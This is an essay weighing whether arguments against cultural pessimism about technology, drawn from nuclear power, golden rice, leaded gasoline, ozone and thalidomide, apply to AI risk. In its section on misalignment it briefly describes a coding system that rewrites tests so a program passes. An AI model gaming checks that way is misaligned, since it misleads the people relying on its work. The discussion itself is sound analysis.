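# Does the Critique of Cultural Pessimism About Technology Apply to AI?

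## The complaint about cultural pessimism and the question of AI

Critics of cultural pessimism claim that societies now overrate the dangers of technology and building, underrate the benefits, and make less progress as a result. They usually point to nuclear power, housing, genetically modified crops and medicine. Many belong to the progress movement, a loose group of writers and organizations who study material progress and want more of it.

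People who accept this critique disagree about whether it applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers warn that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's say in its own future. Those who make the pattern argument respond that caution about AI belongs with caution about earlier technologies, and that people should judge it by how that earlier caution turned out. Others make the exception argument, that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that keep the lessons of those technologies from applying to it.

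### The slowdown since about 1970

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, sets out the critique in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he released online chapter by chapter. He was skeptical at first that progress had slowed, but the statistics changed his mind. In a chapter published in his newsletter in May 2025, he uses figures from the economist Robert Gordon. American output per hour of work grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014, which lengthens the time it takes to double from about 25 years to about 43. Gordon also tracks total factor productivity, which economists treat as a rough measure of technology because its growth is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. It grew by 1.89% a year in the earlier period and has grown by closer to 0.5% a year since, apart from a better decade between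 1994 and 2004.

Official statistics leave out free services such as Wikipedia and online search, so some of the missing growth might just be uncounted. Crawford answers that estimates of the internet's uncounted value are at most a tenth of the output lost to the slowdown. The statistics missed a lot before 1970 too, such as free radio broadcasts and the value of lives saved by cheap penicillin. He also compares two fifty-year periods, which is cruder but easier to picture. The fifty years to 2025 brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, while the fifty years to 1925 brought the telephone and radio, as well as electric power, the car, the airplane, the first synthetic plastics and fertilizers, and the germ theory of disease.

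All this describes growth slowing from an unusually high peak, mainly in the United States. It is still fast by pre-industrial standards.

People disagree about what caused the fall. Gordon points to gains that could happen only once, such as rising levels of schooling and women's entry into paid work. Others think that ideas are running out, but Crawford replies in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that people keep finding new fields as old ones slow. Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* attributes the pause to timing. It argues that many technologies rise at different speeds, and growth seems to stall until they reinforce one another. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *The Great Stagnation* argued that the slowdown was real, expected it to end within twenty years. The investor Peter Thiel blames a culture that has grown less ambitious and more afraid of risk.

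Crawford himself blames several causes, and one of them has little to do with fear of technology. In *A playbook for the next century of progress*, he writes that a few large agencies came to dominate American research funding after the Second World War, and that any single funder has blind spots. The economist Carl Frey makes a similar point about the Soviet Union in a conversation that Chicago Booth published. An aircraft engineer whom the Red Army turned down had perhaps two or three other places to ask, he says, and if they refused too, the idea went no further. The productivity figures are consistent with all of these explanations, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop came from public attitudes.

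### How attitudes turned, in Crawford's account

Crawford nevertheless thinks attitudes are the cause that others neglect. In June 2024 the magazine *Asterisk* published *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange between Crawford and the magazine's editor, Clara Collier, who sympathizes with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. In it, Crawford calls societal attitudes "one of the big causes" of recent stagnation.

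Crawford writes in *How technocracy made us doubt progress* that late nineteenth-century optimists expected moral progress to accompany material progress. As late as January 1914, the industrialist Andrew Carnegie was confident that international peace would soon prevail. Two world wars ended that expectation. By then, industry had also injured and killed people, including match workers whose jaws rotted from phosphorus and patients who died from untested drugs.

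People reacted at first by asking experts to manage progress from above, an approach Crawford calls technocracy. New federal agencies appeared, and the official register of American regulations grew more than tenfold between 1936 and 1972. The next generation distrusted these experts, and Crawford argues that the counterculture of the 1960s rejected progress along with authority because technocracy had tied the two together. Trust in government fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% a decade later. In 1971, a court applying the new National Environmental Policy Act to a proposed nuclear plant wrote of the government's commitment to control "the destructive engine of material 'progress.'"

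That act also shows how a modest rule can grow. It requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their major actions, and the early descriptions ran to fewer than ten pages. Opponents of projects then sued over details that an agency had left out, and each victory raised the standard for later descriptions. The average one now takes almost five years and runs to several hundred pages, not counting appendices. Crawford thinks regulators face similar pressure to keep tightening rules, because the public blames them when they approve something harmful and rarely notices when they hold back something useful. A former Food and Drug Administration official recalled that a superior delayed approval of human insulin in the 1980s because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

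The evidence for some links in this account is stronger than for others. Crawford can show the mechanism at work in particular laws and agencies. For public attitudes as a whole, he relies on the journalist John Burn-Murdoch's analysis of English, French and German books, which found that the use of words about progress and the future has fallen by 25% in recent decades, while the use of words about caution, worry and risk has risen. Books are an indirect guide to what the public thinks, and Crawford refers readers to a further investigation of how far to trust the result.

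Collier raises a harder problem. She points out that most of the inventions that define modern life date from roughly the 1880s to the 1930s, when fear about what industry was doing to people was widespread, and that people invented less in the optimistic 1950s. If she is right, widespread anxiety can accompany very fast progress, and public confidence may come more from stability than from invention. Crawford could reply that anxious people in 1900 had fewer legal means of stopping a project, but that would shift much of the explanation from fear to legal rules.

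### Why AI divides people who accept the critique

Collier accepts much of the critique. She calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible policy mistake, but she still worries about AI. She first disagrees with Crawford about how much anyone can know. Many people in the progress movement refuse to put a probability on AI catastrophe because it depends on too many unknowns that nobody has thought of yet. Collier also distrusts the numbers, but she doesn't think the risk is unknowable, since most of the arguments start from existing systems and cover only the coming years or decades.

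In the exchange with Crawford, Collier recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an early essay on steering technology towards safer inventions, thought humanity might need to build highly capable AI sooner, as a defense against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford takes this as a sign that even careful people are bad at predicting the order in which dangers will arrive. The example is equally a reason to doubt confident alarms and confident reassurance.

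They also disagree about how fragile progress is. Crawford thinks it is easily lost, because most inventive periods in history were short and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. If so, a new restriction may do lasting damage. He thinks many effective altruists believe that technology advances almost regardless of what anyone does, so a restriction can provide at most a decade or two to prepare. Collier admits that people who raise an alarm cannot control how strongly the public responds, and she can imagine AI safety advocates repeating the mistake made over nuclear power.

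The potential gains from AI raise the stakes of this debate. World output grew by a fraction of a percent a year in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. Crawford writes in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* that AI is the best candidate for a technology that could lift growth into double digits, though he also warns that people might let AI think and decide for them. To someone who believes that timidity has already held back growth for fifty years, AI looks like the way out, and needless caution about it would do more damage than any earlier caution. Someone who finds the warnings about AI credible can accept the same estimate of its power and conclude that it calls for more caution.

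Some of that power has now been demonstrated. In July 2025 Crawford cited a trend suggesting that in less than a decade AI agents would handle software tasks that take people days or weeks. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

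### Four positions

People can judge caution about technology in general and caution about AI separately, which gives four possible positions. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that caution is usually wrong, including for AI. He complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission and expects the same ideas to threaten fusion. He writes that "any deceleration" of AI will mean more deaths, because AI could prevent many, including those from car crashes and pandemics. He counts the lives AI would save but not those it might take, so his argument will persuade only readers who already think the danger is small.

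Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and policy, thinks caution is usually wrong but is right for AI. In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), he wants far fewer restrictions on housing, energy and most other things, but he takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously. He also suggests why other supporters of progress, including Andreessen and Cowen, dismiss that risk with arguments he finds strangely weak. They act as if society had a single dial for progress, so that any talk of AI's dangers turns it down for everything, including reactors and apartment blocks. They therefore cannot make a narrow exception for AI, even if they would prefer one. Mowshowitz thinks there is some truth in this picture. If he had to use such a dial, he would turn it up, even for AI, because he thinks a richer and less desperate society would make better decisions about AI. His exception therefore depends on people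 being able to treat AI separately in practice.

Crawford falls somewhere between these two, and his position shows that "caution" can mean several different things. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress, 2023), he describes safety as one of the achievements of progress and urges technologists to look for AI's risks and solve them. He favors thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but he opposes licenses for AI chips or training runs, and any agency that would have to approve systems before release.

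The group Second Renaissance argues in a set of slides on technology and culture, published in March 2026, that caution is usually right, including for AI. The slides describe a pattern of "Unleash first, understand later", in which the stakes rise each time. This is also an argument from a pattern, but it favours more caution. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this position on AI. It calls the dominant vision of AI, large autonomous systems that outperform people, "both unproductive and dangerous", partly because this vision concentrates power in an engineering elite. The paper favours AI that supports human cooperation, so its caution concerns the direction of the technology more than its speed.

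The remaining view, that caution is usually right but misplaced for AI, is coherent, but hardly anyone defends it. Someone who supports long drug trials might think AI too weak to hurt anybody. Crawford suggests that fears about AI stayed marginal for years for a similar reason, because most people did not believe AI would work. The systems of 2026 have made that doubt hard to maintain.

### Two questions that people run together

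Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether the record of other technologies is evidence about that danger. A person can reject every comparison with nuclear power and still find the case for AI risk unconvincing. The comparison might also be fair, and AI might still turn out to be the case where the alarm was justified.

Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says he often thinks about the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who felt certain that they were right to fight nuclear power. Their example gives anyone alarmed about AI good reason to distrust the feeling of certainty, but it isn't evidence about what an AI system will do.

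The most serious warnings about AI concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Many of these warnings start from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. For example, a coding system told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. AI can also do harm without misalignment, and Crawford gives the example of an ordinary software bug in a system that controls aircraft or power plants.

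To judge AI by the historical record, one must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases one treats as similar. An insurer pricing a policy for a sixty-year-old smoker, for example, looks at other sixty-year-old smokers. For AI, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, lists the printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the camera and the automobile, all of which people feared or resisted before accepting them. One could instead list the machine gun, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb. The conclusion about AI depends largely on which list one chooses.

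The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the reference class. If three houses in a thousand burn down each year, the base rate of fire is 0.3% a year. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero, though it grants that the past is a limited guide. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only observe a history in which humans have survived.

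In forecasting, taking the outside view means predicting from the record of similar cases, and taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand. A homeowner takes the outside view if she expects her renovation to take a year because her neighbors' renovations did, and the inside view if she adds up the builder's schedule. The pattern argument relies on the outside view, while the exception argument is that the details of AI matter too much for us to rely on the record of similar cases.

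Past warnings can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of harm that led to caution and turned out to be unfounded. Railway proposals in 1820s Britain met enormous opposition, partly from people who thought eighteen or twenty miles an hour far too fast for passengers. A missed warning is a sound one that people ignored or acted on too late. Doctors described the jaw disease of match workers in the 1840s, but most governments waited until the early twentieth century to ban the phosphorus that caused it. The psychologist Steven Pinker places fears of AI in a line of disaster tales that includes Faust, Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice. Such tales are evidence that people enjoy imagining catastrophe, but they have no real outcomes to count. Second Renaissance, by contrast, uses the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate how technology really behaves.

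A tally of alarms, however carefully sorted into sound and unsound, would leave out dangers that people failed to foresee. When X-rays were new, people thought they were harmless and used them as amusements at parties and carnivals. Technicians worked without shielding, and many later had to have their hands amputated.

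## Historical cases: what caution cost and what it prevented

Critics of cultural pessimism cite nuclear power more than almost any other case. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied only about 20% since the late 1980s, as Jeffrey Heninger notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). Critics say that fearful activists and regulators made reactors too expensive to build, and that people then died from pollution from the coal and gas plants that ran instead. Many people who worry about AI accept this account. The evidence about the pollution is fairly good, but it is harder to tell how much of the expense came from fear.

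### How American reactors became expensive

Nuclear plants that American utilities began building in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Brian Potter's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) traces this rise. Between 1971 and 1978, the number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 to 143. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes and keep backup equipment far enough from the main equipment that one fire could not disable both. An industry group estimated that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

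The timing of the changes made them more expensive. Whenever regulators learned of a new way for a reactor to fail, they changed the rules, often for plants that were already half finished, and crews sometimes had to tear out completed work. According to one account of building California's Diablo Canyon plant, when two components got in each other's way, the crew had to document the conflict, send it to an engineer, and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times, for conflicts that a crew at an ordinary power station would have fixed on the spot. The shortest construction time for an American reactor rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an eighteen-month delay could add about 7% to the cost of a plant's electricity.

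Potter cites a 1980 study that blames new rules for a 176% rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, and the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* criticizes supporters of nuclear power who deny that regulation had much effect. The evidence for later years is more mixed. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided the cost of one standard design into 61 categories, followed them from 1976 to 1987, and found that 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Some of this was a response to new rules, and Potter takes the paper to show that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise. But the paper also found that American builders did not build plants more cheaply with practice. In three of the four standard designs it examined,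 the first plant cost the least.

Other evidence also suggests that regulation was not the only cause of high costs. Reactors cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea and China but more than $8,000 in the West. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attribute the gap mainly to project design and construction management, according to McMahon's *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the west*. Costs were also rising before the big protests of the 1970s. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* reports that they rose by 15–20% in the year to March 1968, partly because of wages, materials and interest, and partly because safety requirements were already changing. Later in the 1970s utilities postponed or canceled plants because demand for electricity was weak and money was hard to raise.

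Some of the new rules dealt with real dangers. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Experts thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely, but a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, when the industry had relatively few years of operation behind it. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, is angry about what activists did to nuclear power, but he points out that it still needs some regulation. The complaint is strongest about how regulators tightened the rules. They changed them in the middle of construction and made reactors so expensive that utilities burned more dangerous fuels instead.

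### Deaths from the fuels that replaced reactors

The largest estimate of the harm comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They looked at the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant and found that, after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year than before. Over 34 countries and 38 years this comes to 389 missing reactors, nearly all of them in democracies. They then used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much the air over the nearest city cleared when a nuclear plant opened. They converted the cleaner air into about 816,000 years of life per plant, using an existing index that relates air quality to life expectancy. Multiplying this by the 389 missing reactors gives a loss of about 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States.

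The economist Alex Tabarrok discusses this estimate in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). He thinks the air-quality index is on the high side, but that Chernobyl almost certainly killed many more people by slowing reactor construction than it did directly. Makarin and colleagues are more guarded and warn readers not to take their figure literally. Their pollution data start fifteen years after the accident, and they could not quantify the meltdowns that a smaller fleet may have avoided. They also multiply the number of reactors by a benefit per plant, which probably makes the total too high because many plants have several reactors.

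The dates are a bigger problem. The study counts reactors when they begin operating, but most American reactors that opened in the mid-1980s had taken ten years or more to build. AI Impacts dates the last construction start of that era to 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, so the American fleet would have stopped growing at about the same time even if Chernobyl had never happened. Utilities might have started ordering again without the accident, but most of the 173 reactors that the study counts as missing in the United States are probably missing for other reasons, such as cost, weak demand or Three Mile Island. Coal smoke killed people regardless of why the reactors weren't built, but the 141 million years are poor evidence of how much the fear after Chernobyl harmed Americans.

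The study also suggests that public timidity did not do all the damage, and that some of the apparent cultural fear was a rival industry protecting its business. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies raised their donations to American political campaigns by about 40% relative to other firms. Members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, mainly when the vote was close. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power, but did not speak more often about health or clean water.

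Germany is a cleaner test, because its politicians acted suddenly and for reasons largely unrelated to the electricity market. When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, Germany had seventeen reactors. The government shut eight of them almost at once and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a model on hourly records to predict what each power station would have produced if the reactors had kept running. They found that the phase-out cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year in the years to 2017. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of that, and gas plants and imports replaced most of the rest.

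"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimates that the extra pollution from the phase-out killed about 1,100 people a year. It puts the total cost, including those deaths, climate damage and more expensive fuel, at about $12.2 billion a year after subtracting $0.2 billion for lower accident risk and less nuclear waste. For the policy to break even, Germany would have needed a one-in-three chance of an accident as bad as Fukushima within 21 years.

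The size of this cost is much less certain than its direction. When the same researchers estimated deaths from air monitors near the power stations instead of from reported emissions, the damage from those deaths fell from $8.7 billion a year to $4.3 billion. Using a lower monetary value for each life cut the total cost to $6.4 billion. The main weakness is that they had to estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. It might have built fewer wind and solar farms, since the government raised its target for renewable power after deciding on the phase-out. Allowing for this reduces the cost to $10.4 billion. In the version published in an economics journal in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues give a range of €3 to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, adds that the pattern held through 2019. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* gives a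 larger toll of more than 20,000 deaths since the phase-out began, but this campaign group assumes that fossil fuels replaced all the lost output.

Germany closed working reactors after most of their cost had been paid. Its experience is therefore good evidence against shutting reactors early, but it is less useful for judging whether American utilities in the 1980s should have built new ones at nine times the old price.

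### Aaronson's analogy

In February 2023, when some people were calling for companies to withdraw chatbots such as ChatGPT, Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* compared them to the activists who had fought nuclear power. Aaronson was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He wrote that the activists were certain they were saving the world from meltdowns and nuclear weapons, and he called that certainty "as misplaced as it's possible to be." He argued that by driving up the cost of reactors, they made the world burn more fossil fuel and so helped to cause climate change.

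Aaronson also mocks the American rule that nuclear plants must keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. He caricatures it as the principle that if nuclear power can compete on price, it cannot yet be safe enough. Devanney, who campaigns for changes to such rules, argues that any cost advantage over coal became a reason to demand more protection. The cost of nuclear power rose along with the price of coal in the 1970s, and it stayed high when coal became cheaper again.

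Aaronson blames the activists more than the evidence supports. Poor construction management and fossil-fuel lobbying also played a part, and cars and furnaces would have kept burning fossil fuels even if every power station had been nuclear. He also adds a caveat that people who repeat the analogy tend to leave out. If global warming turned out to be the only thing holding off an ice age, he writes, the activists would have saved civilization after all. He concludes that he will not endorse anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether it ends in utopia or extinction, and he never claims that AI is safe.

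The activists' mistake was to overlook the harm of the alternative. Coal was already killing people, and someone could have counted the deaths. The equivalent for AI would be deaths from diseases that a more advanced AI might have helped to cure. These deaths matter just as much, but they are far harder to estimate, because nobody knows which cures a delay would hold up or for how long. The possible harm from AI itself also differs from that of nuclear power. The emergency response and cleanup at Chernobyl required more than 500,000 workers and about $68 billion, but the rest of the world survived the disaster. Scott Alexander's reply to Aaronson mainly argues that a society can recover from many bad bets but not from one that destroys it.

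Aaronson's own essay also contains a case that favors caution. Nuclear explosives could have dug canals or deflected asteroids, but he notes that governments decided in the 1960s not to normalize their use, and he does not seem to regret that decision. Many people think societies restricted nuclear power too much, but hardly anyone wants to loosen the restrictions on nuclear explosives, though both use atomic energy.

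His advice was to "hold our fire" until we learn more. This was easier to accept in early 2023, when AI systems still struggled with arithmetic. He guessed then that a model smart enough to be frightening could also prove deep theorems, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. This doesn't settle whether they are dangerous, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics and harmless, but we have learned a good deal since he advised waiting.

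### Golden rice and challenge trials

Golden rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version of golden rice in 2000, but no government let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked that permission in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that, in India alone, the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade.

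Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, dispute this estimate's assumption that golden rice was a finished product that opponents kept from farmers. The original rice contained little beta-carotene, a much richer version followed only in 2005, and breeders then had trouble matching the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. If they are right, activists and regulators are responsible for only part of the delay. Their objection is weaker for the years since 2021, when the rice had passed its safety reviews and a court stopped it anyway.

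In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, so they can learn within weeks whether a vaccine works instead of waiting for enough people to catch the disease. AI Impacts lists such trials among the technologies that regulation has nearly eliminated. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, thousands of people volunteered for them, but regulators relied on ordinary trials. As a rough indication of the stakes, Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year, or 1.2 million a month on average.

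Each month gained would have saved fewer people than that, because factories could not yet make enough doses. Critics also doubted that challenge trials would have gained even a month, because researchers first had to grow a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. The first Covid challenge study, in Britain, infected its first volunteers in March 2021, and by then ordinary trials had already shown that several vaccines worked. Supporters can answer that the British study started late because officials took so long to approve it. Trials in young, healthy volunteers also could not have shown how well a vaccine protected old people, who were most likely to die.

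### Sound warnings and late action

Yglesias names cigarettes and fentanyl, whose harm is now obvious, as inventions the world would be better off without. Leaded gasoline is a more useful comparison, because experts warned about it almost from the start. American companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 the lead additive fatally poisoned five workers at a New Jersey plant, and the next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a federal committee found no grounds for a ban but asked for more research. The government began limiting the lead in gasoline only in the 1970s and banned leaded gasoline for ordinary cars in 1996.

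Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead, most of it from gasoline, had lowered the IQ of Americans living in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points each. They reconstructed exposure for the years before national blood surveys began in 1976, so the estimate is less reliable for older people. Even half that loss would be huge for a product that had substitutes.

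Governments acted much sooner on ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects us from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production, in 1987. CFCs released in the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty did lasting damage, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around 2066. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The estimate depends on a model of a world in which CFC use kept growing.

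People kept their refrigerators because chemists found other coolants. This may be the most important difference from nuclear power, where the most readily available substitute was coal. Caution requires little sacrifice when there is a good alternative, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether there is one for advanced AI.

Thalidomide shows what a slow regulator can prevent. A German company began selling this sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up the application to sell it in the United States from September 1960 because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. At the end of that year a British doctor reported that the drug could damage nerves, and Kelsey asked for more data, including on its use in pregnancy. In November 1961 the pediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe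 birth defects, and the company withdrew it in Germany within two weeks. By then it had harmed at least 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where some women had received samples or bought the drug abroad.

When Frances Kelsey of the FDA first refused to approve thalidomide, nobody had yet identified the risk of birth defects. She protected people from it by insisting on evidence that the company did not have. Two decades later, another FDA official held back human insulin for fear of looking hasty. The agency's habit of delay saved thousands of American children from thalidomide but also kept useful drugs from patients, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

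### Technologies that societies held back

In 2023 several writers thought people could not stop AI for decades without doing serious damage elsewhere. Matthew Barnett expected an indefinite pause to require "a worldwide police state", because research would otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had suggested that without advanced AI humanity would just be waiting for an asteroid.

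Heninger answers with the example of nuclear power. Regulation made reactors uneconomical in the United States, and none begun after 1978 opened until 2023. This probably slowed growth somewhat, but other industries carried on. Someone told in 1978 only about the coming gap in reactor openings might have guessed that a nuclear war or an economic collapse would cause it. Heninger concludes that a halt in one field need not halt the rest, and that the same could be true of AI.

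Heninger's other examples vary in strength. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. One researcher in China altered the genes of human babies, and the authorities arrested him. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Heninger also explains why banned work often fails to move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Russia and China loosened their rules and approved Covid vaccines before the West did, but their vaccines worked less well.

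Some of these bans were violated, however. Heninger acknowledges that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Nuclear power mostly slowed rather than stopped. Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and about $2 billion each, and that the newest designs are far less likely to melt down than older ones. Heninger replies that even new reactors use basic designs from before 1970. If the aim is to keep a technology from advancing, stagnation may be enough, even if construction continues. But it would not reassure someone who thinks that a single secret AI project could cause a catastrophe.

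Heninger lists three ways in which AI may be harder to hold back than other technologies, and some of his replies have held up better than others. One is that AI researchers can work from anywhere. He answers that governments can apply the law where researchers live, and that American law reaches far beyond American borders. This is still true, but it helps little against a country that refuses to cooperate.

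AI systems are also easy to copy. Heninger answers that most proposed rules cover the specialized chips developers need to train powerful systems, and that only one or a few companies in the world can do some of the steps in making those chips. That remains his best argument, but it applies only to future systems, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Heninger himself writes that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread.

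He also grants that powerful AI would bring its adopters great wealth, but argues that policymakers can't know this because AI companies' promises sound much like the hype around any other technology. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so officials can look at results. The temptation to defect from a ban is therefore stronger than it was with nuclear reactors, because coal could supply the same electricity.

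The claim that other fields would carry on also needs some adjustment, because many biologists would lose a tool if governments halted AI, whereas they lost nothing when utilities stopped ordering reactors. Biologists made progress before they had AI, so Heninger can still say that a halt would not bring collapse. But it would probably reduce growth more than the halt in nuclear power did, and his cases don't show how much more. They also don't show whether a halt would be wise, since they include both the ban on biological weapons, which almost everyone supports, and the restrictions on challenge trials, which many people regret.

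### What case studies cannot show

We know about these cases because they are striking. Hardly anyone writes about warnings that people safely ignored, or rules whose harms and benefits were both small. A writer can use reactors and golden rice to argue that caution kills, or lead and thalidomide to argue that it saves lives, without getting any facts wrong. To find out how often warnings are sound, researchers would have to choose which warnings to count before knowing how they turned out.

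Every estimate of what caution cost or prevented also depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could describe in some detail what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors running, because they had hourly records of the same power stations. For the United States, they have to guess how many reactors utilities would have ordered without the rules of the 1970s, what those reactors would have cost, and whether one would have melted down. For the ozone treaty, they have to guess how much CFC the world would otherwise have used by the end of this century.

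Thalidomide is the clearest case because Germany sold the drug and the United States did not, so we can compare outcomes in the two countries. An existential catastrophe from AI would leave no unaffected country for comparison. If caution prevented one, nothing would happen, and critics could reasonably ask whether there had been any danger.

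## The record of past alarms and what it predicts about AI

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, came close to choosing his cases before anyone knew how they would turn out. He took 31 public alarms about the health risks of technology, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, and checked a generation later which had held up. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of Mazur's book of the same name, he judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Anyone who had dismissed all 31 would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

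Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was sound. Warnings more often proved true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a citizens' group. They also proved true more often when they appeared on their own than when the press was already full of other scares. Hype made no difference. For AI these signs are mixed. Some of the best-known warnings come from leading AI researchers, but others come from campaigners, and all of them appear alongside alarms about jobs, cheating and data centers. The gravest ones are also forecasts rather than measured results, such as a laboratory's finding of tumors in rats.

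Lawless listed only alarms that grew into public controversies, so Mazur's 18 out of 31 is not a rate for warnings in general. Those cases are still the closest thing to a fair sample that anyone has collected.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies of warnings that governments had ignored. The editors had asked industry for examples of governments acting on false alarms, but received none that they thought suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for such examples and interviewed experts in industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They collected a larger set of cases, 88 in all, in which somebody had claimed that a government overreacted. Most came from four works,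 including Mazur's.

Only four cases passed both tests for a false alarm. First, a regulator must have acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. This judgement was based on reviews by international scientific bodies, or on national agencies if there were no such reviews, with journal articles as a last resort.

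| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, but scientists later concluded that it does not affect people in the same way. The FDA was slow to let companies sterilize food with radiation, even after the evidence showed that the food was safe to eat. The other two false alarms were about diseases. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop blight to return and do great damage. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu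 infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the program over reports of a rare nerve disease.

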